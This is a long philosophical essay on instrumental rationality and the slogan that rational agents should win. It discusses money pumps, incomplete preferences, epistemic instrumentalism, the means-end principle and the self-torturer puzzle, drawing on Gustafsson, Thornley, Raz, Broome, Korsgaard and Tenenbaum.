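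Finally, some people test a method by whether its recommendations seem right. They say, for instance, that a theory must be mistaken if it implies that we have no idea whether trying to do good does any good. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that anyone who judges actions by their consequences can't also reject a theory for failing to recommend a favourite action. This is the least convincing part of their case. They accept their own basic principles because "our philosophical conscience can't deny them", which sounds like intuition too. They would need to explain why intuitions about general principles deserve more trust than their opponents' intuitions about particular conclusions.

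### Keeping a principle because it works

The principles they have in mind include Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, and the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

The commuter needs something like the razor to choose between two hypotheses. One is that the bus will go on being punctual on about 70 per cent of mornings, and the other is that it has been so until now but will never come again from Monday. Both fit her record equally well, but she dismisses the second because it adds a special date for no reason. If she combines the razor with her evidence and a few further principles, she ends up with something close to Yudkowsky's Bayesian view, though other principles would lead her to a different view. Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement wherever the principles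 they accept leave a question open, and they admit that this may leave an impartial altruist with no idea what to do.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that all these principles are practical. The reader argued that we adopted them because they tended to lead to correct conclusions, and that we would drop any that stopped doing so. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the only reason to stick to a way of reasoning is the belief that it wins. But in a passage that Clifton and DiGiovanni quote, he recognized that defending Occam's razor by its past success is circular. If the razor has worked until now, the hypothesis that it will keep working and the hypothesis that it will stop tomorrow fit the past equally well. We believe the first because it is simpler, which means we are using the razor to defend itself. David Hume raised the same difficulty in the eighteenth century about justifying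 induction by its past success.

The charge of circularity seems right, though it proves less than it might appear to. The reader on the forum is right that we would trust simplicity less if simple theories kept failing. But "it has failed so far, so it will probably fail again" is already an inference from past to future. A track record can't give anyone a reason to start learning from experience, though it can correct someone who already does. It isn't obvious that Clifton and DiGiovanni do better, because one person may in good conscience deny a principle that another can't. They concede that in some sense anything probably goes, but say that we can still reflect on which principles we find most compelling, as we do in ethics. The circle is more awkward for someone who has said that every rule except winning is open to revision, since he has to hold at least one other rule fixed while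 he works out what wins.

Another commenter suggested that the razor is only a guide to which hypothesis to test next, because simple hypotheses are the easiest to disprove. This would avoid the circularity, and it might suit a researcher with plenty of time, but the commuter has to leave the house tomorrow, before the tests are finished.

### Paying to end up where you started

Even if avoiding dominated strategies leaves beliefs wide open, it may do more to settle what a rational person's preferences can be like. The usual argument for this is the "money pump". The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins in 1955 with a newly hired professor and three contracts:

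- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets more prestige for only $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. She holds contract A. The dean lets her swap it for C if she pays him $20. For another $20 he lets her swap C for B, and for a third $20 he lets her swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

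If she knows that these three offers are coming, she can protect herself. She can see that once she holds B she will pay to return to A, so the second swap would in effect bring her back to A with $60 gone. She therefore stops at C, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers. To catch someone with this much foresight, Gustafsson changes the offers. The dean now makes them in this order, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one:

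1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

She works backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but then she would have had to turn down C at the end despite preferring it to A.

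Gustafsson argues that if certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on whom one happens to meet. He doesn't claim that people with circular preferences will lose money or that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, and his argument isn't meant to show that consistent preferences are useful. This principle is plausible, but it is about rationality and is not a finding about what works. Someone who cared only about results could answer that she will sort out her preferences when she meets a dean like that.

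Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the argument. On a view called time-slice rationality, which Clifton and DiGiovanni mention, the professor at nine o'clock and the professor at ten are in effect different decision-makers, so the later one has no duty to avoid the $60 loss that appears only when their choices are added together.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

The goal-based account requires an agent to be able to rank the possible outcomes, not just to avoid circular preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. One condition is completeness, which means that given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness is a premise of the theorem, so the theorem can't be a reason to believe that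 rational people's preferences are complete.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a woman who is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, as she would be between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one would make her prefer it. But adding a dollar to the egg or the album doesn't make her prefer either one. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it means her preferences are incomplete.

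A collector might try to exploit this. He offers the woman the album for her egg, and then offers to return the egg for the album plus $1. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up with her own egg and $1 less.

To stop this, Thornley proposes never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus $1, so she keeps the album. Keeping it doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg minus $1 to the album.

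The rule never forces someone to take something she likes less if she can look ahead and her definite preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers gold to silver and silver to tin, she also prefers gold to tin. Suppose the rule forbade her a silver spoon because she had earlier turned down a gold one, and the only other spoon left was tin. She likes both remaining spoons less than the gold one, so if she had known what was coming, she would have taken the gold spoon in the first place.

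A simpler rule, which Thornley credits to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something you definitely prefer. This rule also protects the woman from the collector, but it can cost her money. If his second offer were the egg plus $1, she would already have refused the first swap and so missed a free dollar. Under Thornley's rule she can make both swaps.

Gustafsson would not accept this escape. He argues that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. The egg she gave up is a sunk cost, so once she holds the album it can't be irrational to swap it for the egg less $1. If the two swaps together are irrational, her mistake must have been the first one. He infers that she should be cautious. She shouldn't pass up an option if going on might leave her with a worse version of it and can't get her anything she prefers. Caution protects her from this collector, but a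 more cunning one can turn it against her. He makes up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less $1.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either option. At the third, caution requires her to take the album, because otherwise she might end up with the album less $1. At the second, she might pay the $2 or go on and get the album. So if she goes on at the first offer, she risks paying $2, and no later outcome is definitely better than paying $1, so she pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

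Under Thornley's rule, she never pays anything. She refuses to pay $1 and then can't pay $2, because that would be worse. She may take the album. If she turns that down too, she won't accept the album less $1, so she keeps the egg.

Who is right depends on whether she may take her past offers into account. Gustafsson's principle is good advice to someone who keeps going to a dull evening class because he has paid for it. But the woman's rule uses the past only to decide between options when she prefers neither, so she loses nothing by following it. Anyone who judges rules by their results will struggle to find fault with one that stops her from losing a dollar to the collector. Gustafsson can still call the rule irrational, but only by appealing to something other than winning.

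He does have an answer to the worry that no one could rank everything. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, only a method for adding them, and in the same way a person needs only a method for ranking whatever she is asked to compare. That deals with the size of the task. It doesn't help the woman with the egg and the album, who has compared them and still has no ranking. (Thornley was writing about artificial agents, but his rule works just as well for people.)

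### False beliefs that pay

Good reasoning and success conflict most clearly when a false belief is profitable. In one imaginary country, nearly everyone believes in a crocodile god and the best jobs go to the devout. A newcomer sees no evidence that the god exists. If she wants to succeed, she should at least pretend to believe. If her neighbours are good at spotting hypocrites, she might do better still by actually believing. Believing could then be instrumentally rational, but it would be epistemically irrational, because a good job doesn't make the god any more likely to exist.

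One might answer that a country that values devotion above engineering will have dangerous bridges, and that neighbours with better bridges and medicine will overtake it. This is a good reason for the country to change, but not much of one for the newcomer, whose private faith won't make a bridge collapse. A better answer is that she needed an accurate view of her neighbours to see that faith would benefit her. If she talks herself into the religion, she may be slow to notice when the priests lose power and her faith stops being useful. Useful false beliefs are therefore risky, but some will still be worth the risk.

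Epistemic instrumentalism treats accuracy as one more goal, and reasoning well as taking good means to it. On this view, the newcomer ought to follow the evidence only because doing so serves some aim of hers. The best-known objection comes from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) discusses a version of one of his examples. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and wants to watch it that evening without knowing how it ends. A colleague, thinking Max has already seen it, shouts that she knew the hero would die. Believing her seems to serve none of Max's goals, and it will spoil his evening. Yet he obviously has good reason to believe her. Kelly concluded that people's reasons for belief don't depend on their goals in the way instrumentalism requires. He also denied that people typically have a general goal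 of believing the truth, which might have explained Max's reason.

Willoughby replies that a goal needn't be in anyone's mind. A child playing his first game of chess has an interest in castling early, even if he has never heard of castling, because it will help him win. Similarly, people who never think about their health still need it for most of what they want to do. Willoughby calls such things "embedded goals" and argues that following the evidence is one of the most deeply embedded. It helps people find coffee, keep their friends' respect and carry out plans they haven't made yet. Max doesn't want to insult his colleague by refusing to believe her, and if he gets into the habit of ignoring evidence, he may ignore it when it matters.

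Willoughby accepts that an imaginary Max whose only goal in life is to believe that the hero survived has no epistemic reason to believe otherwise. Most philosophers apparently disagree, but Willoughby thinks their intuition is mistaken. Following the evidence is useful to nearly everyone nearly all the time, so we have learned to treat it as binding on everyone, and that habit misleads us in a case as strange as that of a man with a single goal. Willoughby also finds it suspicious that Kelly's side has to claim that evidence binds us for a second reason, unrelated to its usefulness. It would be a remarkable coincidence if good reasoning, which people learned to value because it is useful, were also valuable in an unrelated way.

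This explains well why people care about evidence in general, but it is less convincing about the ordinary Max. He could spare his colleague's feelings by nodding, and one lapse over a television series is unlikely to ruin his judgement. As with refusing to pay a blackmailer, a disposition that is useful overall may be no use this time. Even if protecting her feelings and his judgement does give him some reason to believe her, it seems to be the wrong one. His reason for believing that the hero died should be that someone who watched the episode has just told him so.

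Willoughby's account also distinguishes evidence from reward. The newcomer has an epistemic reason not to believe in the crocodile god, because accuracy helps her with so much else, and a practical reason to believe, because of the jobs. The practical reason may well be stronger. If she converts and is promoted, she will have won, but her promotion won't be evidence that the god exists.

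## Whether having a goal gives a reason to pursue it

Suppose a president wants above all to stay in office. He correctly believes that he will lose the next election unless he poisons his rival. He buys an untraceable poison, arranges an alibi and wins. By Yudkowsky's definition he was instrumentally rational, because he chose the action that led to the outcome he ranked highest. But it sounds odd to say that he had a good reason to buy the poison, and some philosophers think he had no reason at all.

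The president's intentions and beliefs fit together, but that doesn't settle whether he has a reason to act as he does. The answer depends on where reasons come from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two theories. On a desire-based theory, people have reason to do whatever would best achieve what they most want for its own sake, so the president has a reason to poison his rival. On a value-based theory, he has a reason only if what he wants is worth having.

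### Hume on reason and desire

Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the view that we can use reason to pursue our ends but not to judge them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay describes the project that grew out of this view, of explaining what people ought to do by what they desire. The practical use of reason is then to work out how to get what we desire. Kant's followers reply that "ought" expresses a command of reason that holds whatever anyone desires. On the Humean view, the president can go wrong only about the facts, for instance by choosing a poison that doesn't work. The slogan fits this view because it lets him decide what counts as winning.

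Hume may not have believed that having a goal gives a reason to pursue it. He thought that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that desires and intentions can't be true or false because they don't represent anything. On this view, if a driver heading for Memphis stays on the wrong highway, his belief about the road is mistaken, but his intention to stay on it is not unreasonable in itself. Some scholars conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason in general, though others dispute this. If he was, he is no ally of the Rationalists, because he would deny that failing to pursue one's goals is irrational.

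An example from the philosopher John Broome is a problem for the sceptical view as an account of instrumental rationality. A man in a burning hotel wants to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, yet he is obviously irrational. The driver, by contrast, may have followed a good map that was out of date, which is not irrational.

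### Creating reasons by wanting things

If the president's goal gave him a reason to buy poison, he would have created that reason simply by adopting the goal. Anyone could create a reason to do anything this way, a problem philosophers call bootstrapping. Saying that the reason is weak and outweighed by the reasons against murder doesn't help much. Raz (2005) insists in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that the goal of killing an innocent person is no reason at all to buy poison.

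Someone who thinks that reasons come from desires has a partial answer. A man whose strongest desire is for good health doesn't get a reason to light a cigarette just by deciding to smoke, because his reasons depend on what he most wants. So people can't create reasons at will. But the president does want to stay in office more than anything else, so on this theory he has a reason to try to stay.

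All the same, something would be wrong with him if he kept his goal, remained convinced that only poison would achieve it, and never formed any intention to use poison. The means–end principle is supposed to explain what. It comes in two forms:

- **Narrow:** If you intend an end, and believe that you will achieve it only if you now intend a certain means, then you must intend that means.
- **Wide:** You must either not intend the end, or not believe that you will achieve it only if you now intend that means, or intend the means.

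Each part of the condition matters. The person has to intend the end, since it isn't irrational to want a BMW but refuse the sort of job that would pay for one. Intending the means also has to be necessary for achieving the end. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt doesn't have to intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending it, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. The condition includes the word "now" because people can leave some decisions until later. In a reply to his critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz gives the example of someone who intends to retire to the seaside in twenty years but has no plans for it yet. Raz thinks even the careful version is too strict, because a smoker may believe that he can give up only by stopping at once and still be working up the resolve, without being irrational.

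By the narrow form, the president must intend to poison his rival. If people also ought to do whatever rationality requires, it follows that he ought to poison him. Broome avoided this conclusion by adopting the wide form. The president can satisfy it by giving up his goal, so it doesn't follow that he ought to kill anyone. (He could also satisfy it by ceasing to believe that poison is necessary, but he should do that only if he has evidence of another way to win.)

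Broome pointed out that beliefs work similarly. Someone who believes one thing shouldn't necessarily believe everything that follows from it, because the first belief may be false. If believing something were a reason to believe whatever follows from it, then merely believing a statement would be a reason to believe it, since every statement follows from itself.

Raz objects that the wide form doesn't get rid of the problem. If the president has a reason to "give up the goal or buy the poison", then he has some reason to buy the poison, because buying it is one way of doing what he has reason to do. Broome answers that you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and could do so by eating the lunch on the table or by killing yourself. He says it plainly doesn't follow that you have a reason to kill yourself. Raz replies that perhaps you do have such a reason, but it is too faint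 to notice beside the reasons against. He asks whether the example would be as convincing if your only reason to stay alive were to water a flower this evening.

This reply weakens Raz's original objection. If faint reasons can escape our notice, Broome could say that the president has a faint reason to buy poison and that we overlook it. By then, however, Broome no longer claimed that we ought to do whatever rationality requires. In *Practical Reason*, he argues that how rational you are depends only on your mind, whereas what you ought to do often depends on the world outside it. On this view, the president's plan may be perfectly rational even if he has no reason to carry it out.

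Broome's principle is weaker than the slogan. Someone who abandons every goal as soon as it becomes difficult never violates the wide form, but he fails by the slogan's standard because he never wins anything. Most people also think giving up is worse than succeeding. Raz suggests this is because people have usually thought about the drawbacks of a goal before they settle on it, so a difficulty with the means seldom gives them a new reason to drop it. That is a good reason to persist with a goal one has thought about, but not with every goal one happens to have.

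### Leaving the goals to ethics

A Rationalist can reply that the slogan is about how to pursue goals and that it is for ethics to say which goals are worth pursuing. Most people care about others, so they would lose by their own standards if they poisoned a rival. The president doesn't care about his rival. He is competent and wicked, and on this reply "rational" describes only his competence. (Many Rationalists make a similar claim about intelligence, that any level of it can go with any goal.)

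This reply works if "rational" is purely a description. But Yudkowsky wrote that rational agents *should* win, and the reply makes it unclear what "should" means. It could mean only that an agent who doesn't pursue his goals is incoherent, and then it gives the president no reason to do anything. It could also be real advice, but then it is bad advice for him. The ambiguity rarely matters for most people, because their goals are reasonably decent.

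Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that ethics and instrumental reason can't be separated like this. She claims that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless there were also ends that we must have. Part of her argument is that willing an end is more than wanting it. To will an end is to commit yourself to achieving it, or "to give oneself a law". The president can do this only if he thinks that staying in office is good in some way and that he has a reason to pursue it. If he saw nothing good about staying, he would have no reason to take the means.

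A simpler argument reaches much the same conclusion. A principle about means can only give someone a reason to take the means to an end if they already have a reason to pursue that end. If no one has a reason to pursue any end, the principle gives no one a reason to take any means.

One difficulty for Korsgaard is that people sometimes pursue ends they don't think are good. Someone may take revenge while believing that nothing counts in favor of it, and he can still do it sensibly or stupidly. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, wants a theory of rationality to explain this sort of cleverness. Another difficulty is that the president may be wrong to think that staying in office is good. At most, the argument about willing shows that he must *regard* his end as worth pursuing, and Korsgaard needs a further step to show that there are ends he must have. *The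 Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends the opposite view, that there can be norms about means without any moral norms.

Korsgaard also argues that a person who always let timidity, idleness or depression divert him from his ends would never really will anything, and so would not be an agent. This may explain why we need to follow the means–end principle fairly often, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lapse, since the president would still be an agent if he lost his nerve once.

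If Korsgaard is right, winning can't be the one rule beyond question, because a person would first need some principle about which ends to have. Even if her argument only shows how people must regard their ends, they can't leave the worth of those ends entirely to ethics while deciding what to do. The president, for example, has to take some view himself of whether his ends are worth pursuing.

### Whether reasoning about means is a special kind of reasoning

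Raz agrees that the value of the means comes from the value of the end, but he doesn't think that a person has to adopt the end first. A mother who cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old still has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food. Raz's general principle is that if you have a reason to do something, and no better reason defeats it, you have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help you do it. Under this principle, the president has no reason to buy poison. A sick woman does have a reason to take her medicine, but that reason is what the illness is doing to her, not her goal of recovering.

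A worthwhile goal can still affect what someone has reason to do. Someone who has set out to run a marathon every day in August has a much stronger reason to run one on the 20th than someone who is just curious about what it feels like. On Raz's view, this is because the project was worth taking up.

But if goals don't in themselves give us reasons, it is puzzling why we think people are irrational when they ignore the means to their goals. Suppose a woman has decided to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong in her thinking, whether or not she should buy the car. Raz's explanation is that her ability to respond to reasons isn't working properly. He compares this ability to hearing, which is valuable even though not everything we hear is worth hearing. Similarly, a murderer's reasoning may work properly,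 but there is no value in his being rational about how to commit the murder.

Raz then argues that this sort of failure isn't limited to failing to take the means to one's ends. A teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but doesn't, may suffer from weakness of will. So may a teacher who does care but never gets round to commenting on his students' essays. Only the second fails to take the means to his end, yet both fall short of the same standard. Indecision can also stop people from either choosing a goal or pursuing one. Raz concludes that instrumental rationality, as a distinct kind of rationality, is a myth.

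In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), a reply to Raz, David Sobel says this conclusion is too dramatic. If people make the same mistake when they fail to adopt goals they think they should have, we could widen the idea of instrumental rationality to include those cases. He compares instrumental rationality to the validity of an argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if those premises are also true. Failing to act on your own view of what is worth doing is like arguing invalidly, while having the wrong view is like starting from a false premise. The president's reasoning is then valid but unsound.

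Raz answered that Sobel was "just playing with words", since there is no point in calling all the standards instrumental if the same ones apply to all practical reasoning. He also objected to Sobel's talk of people ignoring their own recommendations, because someone who can't make up her mind hasn't recommended anything to herself.

Raz seems right about the indecisive person, but the comparison with validity still holds despite his reply. In Sobel's example, you think it would be crazy to go to a party, decide to go anyway, and forget to bring the beer. Forgetting it is a practical mistake even though you thought the party wasn't worth going to. Raz could say that you must have seen something good in the party, just as a man who gives in to chocolate at least enjoys the taste. Even so, it seems possible to criticise how you went about it without settling whether you should have gone.

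Raz accepts this kind of criticism when he describes the woman with the car, so he and Sobel disagree mainly about whether it needs a separate name. Sobel's version gives the Rationalists most of what they need to describe the president. The slogan is still a poor definition of rationality as a whole because it captures only part of it, just as validity is only part of what makes an argument good.

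### Doing without instrumental rationality

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan rejects instrumental rationality for different reasons. Sylvan uses "instrumental reasoning" to mean starting with an end to bring about, believing that some action would help, and so intending the action as a means. Sylvan argues that much of what philosophers describe this way is something else. A child who builds a toy house doesn't lay each block as a means to building it, because laying the blocks is part of building the house. Buying the blocks is a precondition, which Sylvan also distinguishes from a means. Someone who knocks before entering a friend's room may simply think that knocking is what respecting her privacy involves.

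People sometimes treat their own actions as mere means. A factory worker, for example, might see no point in the work except the wage. Sylvan thinks that such people are alienated from what they do, and that no genuine principle of rationality would require this alienation. Sylvan also argues that rationality always makes an action or attitude better in some respect, and that usefulness can't explain this, since a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

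Sylvan proposes that people act for the sake of things they value, such as equality or truth, rather than taking means to ends. Someone who values equality and liberty might intend to treat others as democratic equals for the sake of those values, and then work out what this involves. The reasoning still goes step by step from large concerns to particular actions, but the smaller actions share in the meaning of the larger ones.

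This is a plausible account of building a toy house, but it is less convincing about the poison. The president sees nothing good in poisoning someone and does it only for its effect. Calling the poisoning a precondition of staying in office seems to change only the label. The same is true of a patient who has a tooth drilled. Sylvan can say that the patient puts up with the drilling for the sake of her health, but she would have no reason to put up with it if she didn't believe it would work. Sylvan's argument is more persuasive as a warning about what it is like to do most things in life only for their effects.

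If Sylvan is right, little of the slogan is true, since a rational person would act for the sake of values that needn't be outcomes to achieve. But the president may still be rational in Sylvan's sense if he poisons his rival for the sake of something he sincerely values, such as the greatness of his country. Sylvan suspects that moral requirements don't follow from the structure of practical reason. If that's right, the objection to the poisoning would have to be an ethical one.

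## Actions that take time and have open-ended goals

The calculation about the bus and the taxi ends when the woman chooses, but she still has to get to her interview. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began instead with what people are in the middle of doing. In *Intention* (1957), she argued that people act intentionally when a "why?" question that asks for their reason applies to what they are doing. The answer is often a larger action already under way. A man is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, and he is making an omelette because he is giving his daughter breakfast.

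In *Life and Action* (2008), the American philosopher Michael Thompson treated this way of explaining one action by another as more basic than explaining it by a desire or an intention. He also stressed that an action in progress extends beyond the moment when we observe it. A woman halfway across a road is crossing it, even if a lorry then makes her turn back. According to Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Interaction* (2023), Thompson and some others think that the man's action was already in progress when he opened the fridge, and that it is somewhat arbitrary to say it began with the first egg. If so, judging the man's choices one at a time may leave out most of what he is doing.

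### A theory that starts with actions

Tenenbaum built a theory of instrumental rationality on this idea in his book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). As he explains in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), such a theory needs starting points that it doesn't criticise, something for reasoning to produce, and rules for getting from one to the other. In decision theory, people start with preferences and arrive at a choice by maximising expected utility, whereas in Tenenbaum's theory they start with one action and arrive at another, as when someone who is making a cake makes the batter. His one rule for choosing means is to take means that are together sufficient for what you are doing. It follows that you shouldn't pursue ends that you know you can't achieve together, since you couldn't take sufficient means to all of them.

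Tenenbaum starts with actions partly because a good choice doesn't guarantee a sensible action. A woman who prefers apples to pears may choose the apple and then climb an electric fence to get it, predictably losing her sense of taste. A decision theorist can say that "the apple, by way of the fence" was a separate option and a bad one. Tenenbaum thinks these corrections would never end, because however finely we describe the options, someone can think of another way to carry them out badly.

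Tenenbaum also thinks decision theory's standard is too demanding for ordinary life. He daydreams on the subway to work until his stop. At any moment he could have marked a student's paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat, and if any of these had greater utility, he fell short of the ideal. Decision theorists can reply that people with limited minds shouldn't try to maximise at every moment. Tenenbaum answers that nothing was wrong with the journey, even by ideal standards, because he was riding to work and he got there.

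His ends don't determine what the best journey would have been. He wants to read novels and to do his job, but he has no view on whether 3,182 novels and barely adequate work would be better than 3,181 novels and slightly better work. Ends like these are indeterminate, because they leave partly open what would count as achieving them. Tenenbaum argues that a theory as tolerant as Hume's about what people want should also allow their ends to be indeterminate. Some versions of decision theory allow for gaps in a person's preferences, like those of the woman with the egg and the album, but Tenenbaum thinks they still leave out how a person pursues something over time.

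### The cake and the radio

A man baking a cake turns on the oven, whips some eggs, listens to the radio for a minute and then measures the flour. In Tenenbaum's blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*, the mixer drowns out the radio, so he can't listen while he mixes. Listening to the radio doesn't help him make the cake, but making the cake limits what else he can do between steps. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, he has to say no, and he can't listen to the radio for so long that the eggs collapse.

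A man who plans to bake a cake is listening to a radio programme he enjoys. It is hard to say exactly how long would be too long to listen, because he hasn't decided how good the cake must be or exactly when it must be ready. Another second of radio will make no difference to either, so at each moment he would rather listen for one more second. If he acts on that preference every time, he will never bake the cake. People who are about to stop looking at social media are in the same position, because one more post never ruins a day's work.

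Tenenbaum concludes that a theory of rationality must permit the man to go back to his baking even though, at that moment, he would prefer to keep listening. It must also require him to use this permission at some point, since otherwise he could listen all afternoon without being open to criticism. But it shouldn't require him to stop at any particular second, because finishing the cake doesn't depend on it. If he has heard a reasonable amount of the programme and still has enough time to bake, he can stop whenever he likes.

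Tenenbaum therefore claims that the man can be rational at every moment of the afternoon and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole. He wanted the cake the whole time and still ruined it, though he did not ruin it at any single moment.

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, accepts much of this but doubts that the man was rational at every moment. She distinguishes what people complete in a moment from what they are doing at that moment. At a quarter past three, he completes only another second of listening, which is harmless. But he may also be frittering away the afternoon, which isn't compatible with baking a cake.

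Tenenbaum replies that frittering something away is like killing someone, not like crossing a road. A woman can be crossing a road that she never gets across, but she can't be killing a man who doesn't die. So he thinks an author who watches television for months and then pulls herself together was never frittering her life away. People may not talk this way, since we might well say that a man was drinking himself to death until he met his wife. Tenenbaum thinks he could concede the point without much damage to his view, and he is probably right, because Andreou agrees that the larger action explains what is wrong at each moment. Someone who looked only at the choice to listen for another second would miss the mistake on either view.

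Mayr worries more about whether the theory can guide anyone. In *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections* (2023), he imagines wanting to read *War and Peace* over the summer but always preferring to swim. On any given morning the theory permits him to do either, so it doesn't seem to constrain him. Tenenbaum answers that the theory requires him to read often enough, and that there is nothing more specific to say. Similarly, a skydiver at the open door of a plane has to jump soon, but no theory could specify the instant she must bend her knees.

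Mayr also objects to Tenenbaum's view of a writer who spends his first weeks watching football, then adopts a stricter routine and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum thinks the writer was never irrational about the book, because he finished it in time and not by luck. Mayr finds it more natural to say that he was irrational at first and then corrected himself. During those first weeks the writer couldn't know that he would reform, so he couldn't tell whether he was following the principle meant to guide him. Mayr's position is more convincing, because Tenenbaum's verdict on the early weeks depends on what happened later, which comes close to calling a choice rational because it turned out well.

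Tenenbaum does accept that someone who expects to go on procrastinating has to change his methods, since otherwise he isn't taking sufficient means. Mayr wants a stronger rule that forbids running too high a risk of being lazy later. If the man on holiday keeps putting off his novel, he may still finish it because he breaks his leg and can't swim, but he left far too much to chance.

### A thousand harmless steps

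Someone might still insist that there must be a best moment to turn off the radio, even if nobody can find it. Tenenbaum argues against this with a puzzle from Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A scientist permanently attaches a device to a woman's body that gives her electric shocks. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. As *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, she can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but she can between distant ones, and some settings would cause her excruciating pain. In Tenenbaum's version, the scientist pays her $100,000 each time she goes up by one, and she can never go back down. (The payment in Quinn's version is $10,000, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009).)

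At every setting she has a good reason to go up, because she gets $100,000 for a change she can hardly notice, if at all. At setting 1,000 she would have $100 million and be in agony, and she would gladly give all the money back to be rid of the device. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. The professor who paid to end up with her original contract had circular preferences too, but the self-torturer's are harder to dismiss because each one seems sensible. Quinn, as quoted by Andreou, said that theorists who call the self-torturer's preferences irrational are too easy on themselves and too hard on her.

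In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman treat her as pursuing a project with no definite point of completion. She wants a relatively pain-free life, just as the man wants a decent cake. She may turn down the next $100,000 for the sake of that life, and she has to do so before the pain gets too bad. She could acceptably stop at any of several settings, and none of them is the correct one.

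Decision theorists can reply that some steps must do her more harm than good, whether or not she notices. Suppose the $100 million is worth 100 to her and the agony is as bad as losing 1,000. Each of the thousand steps then brings her, on average, 0.1 of benefit and 1 of harm. If the pain matters more and the money less as she goes up, there will be a last setting at which she may stop, and every step beyond it is a mistake.

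Tenenbaum answers with a different offer. Suppose a woman already has back pain exactly as bad as the last permissible setting. A company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain by one setting. She won't feel the difference, and the money would pay for a new kitchen. If she has the same preferences as the self-torturer and is as rich as the self-torturer would be at that setting, a decision theorist has to call her irrational for accepting, which seems absurd. Tenenbaum can say that she should take the money, because her hopes of a life without much pain are threatened by a long series of such offers but not by a single one.

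Both views have strange implications. One implies that a patient should turn down a kitchen because of a pain she can't feel, and the other that none of a thousand steps does more harm than good, even though together they ruin someone's life. The arithmetic works only if the harm of the whole series is the sum of the harms of its steps, which Tenenbaum denies. And if there is a last permissible setting, the woman has no obvious way to find it, so she would have to pick a setting that was clearly low enough, as Tenenbaum advises.

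The puzzle may have more to do with vague words than with rationality. Adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, yet a million grains are a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and few of them think it calls for a new theory of how to act. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson says that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument can't succeed if vague projects are just more examples of this paradox. He argues that it fails for most such projects and for the self-torturer. Tenenbaum says he can raise a very similar puzzle using repeated gambles with no vague thresholds. Suppose each $100,000 came with a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent agony. Many people might take one such gamble, but someone who took a thousand would have only a 37 per cent chance of escaping the agony.

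The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) doubts that people's goals are vague. Less pain is always better, so the wish to avoid pain comes in degrees and has no fuzzy threshold. Writing a book is similar, on this view, since it would be odd to aim for a vague level of "good enough". This is plausible about pain, but less so about books. An author may want her book to be thorough, readable and finished soon, and although each of these comes in degrees, that doesn't tell her how much thoroughness is worth another month.

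### Making a plan and keeping to it

According to White (2017), the most common solution to Quinn's puzzle is that the woman should make a reasonable plan about when to stop and then stick to it. White thinks both this solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's are incomplete. Anyone who recommends a plan has to explain which plans are reasonable and why she shouldn't change hers when she reaches the setting she chose and is offered another $100,000.

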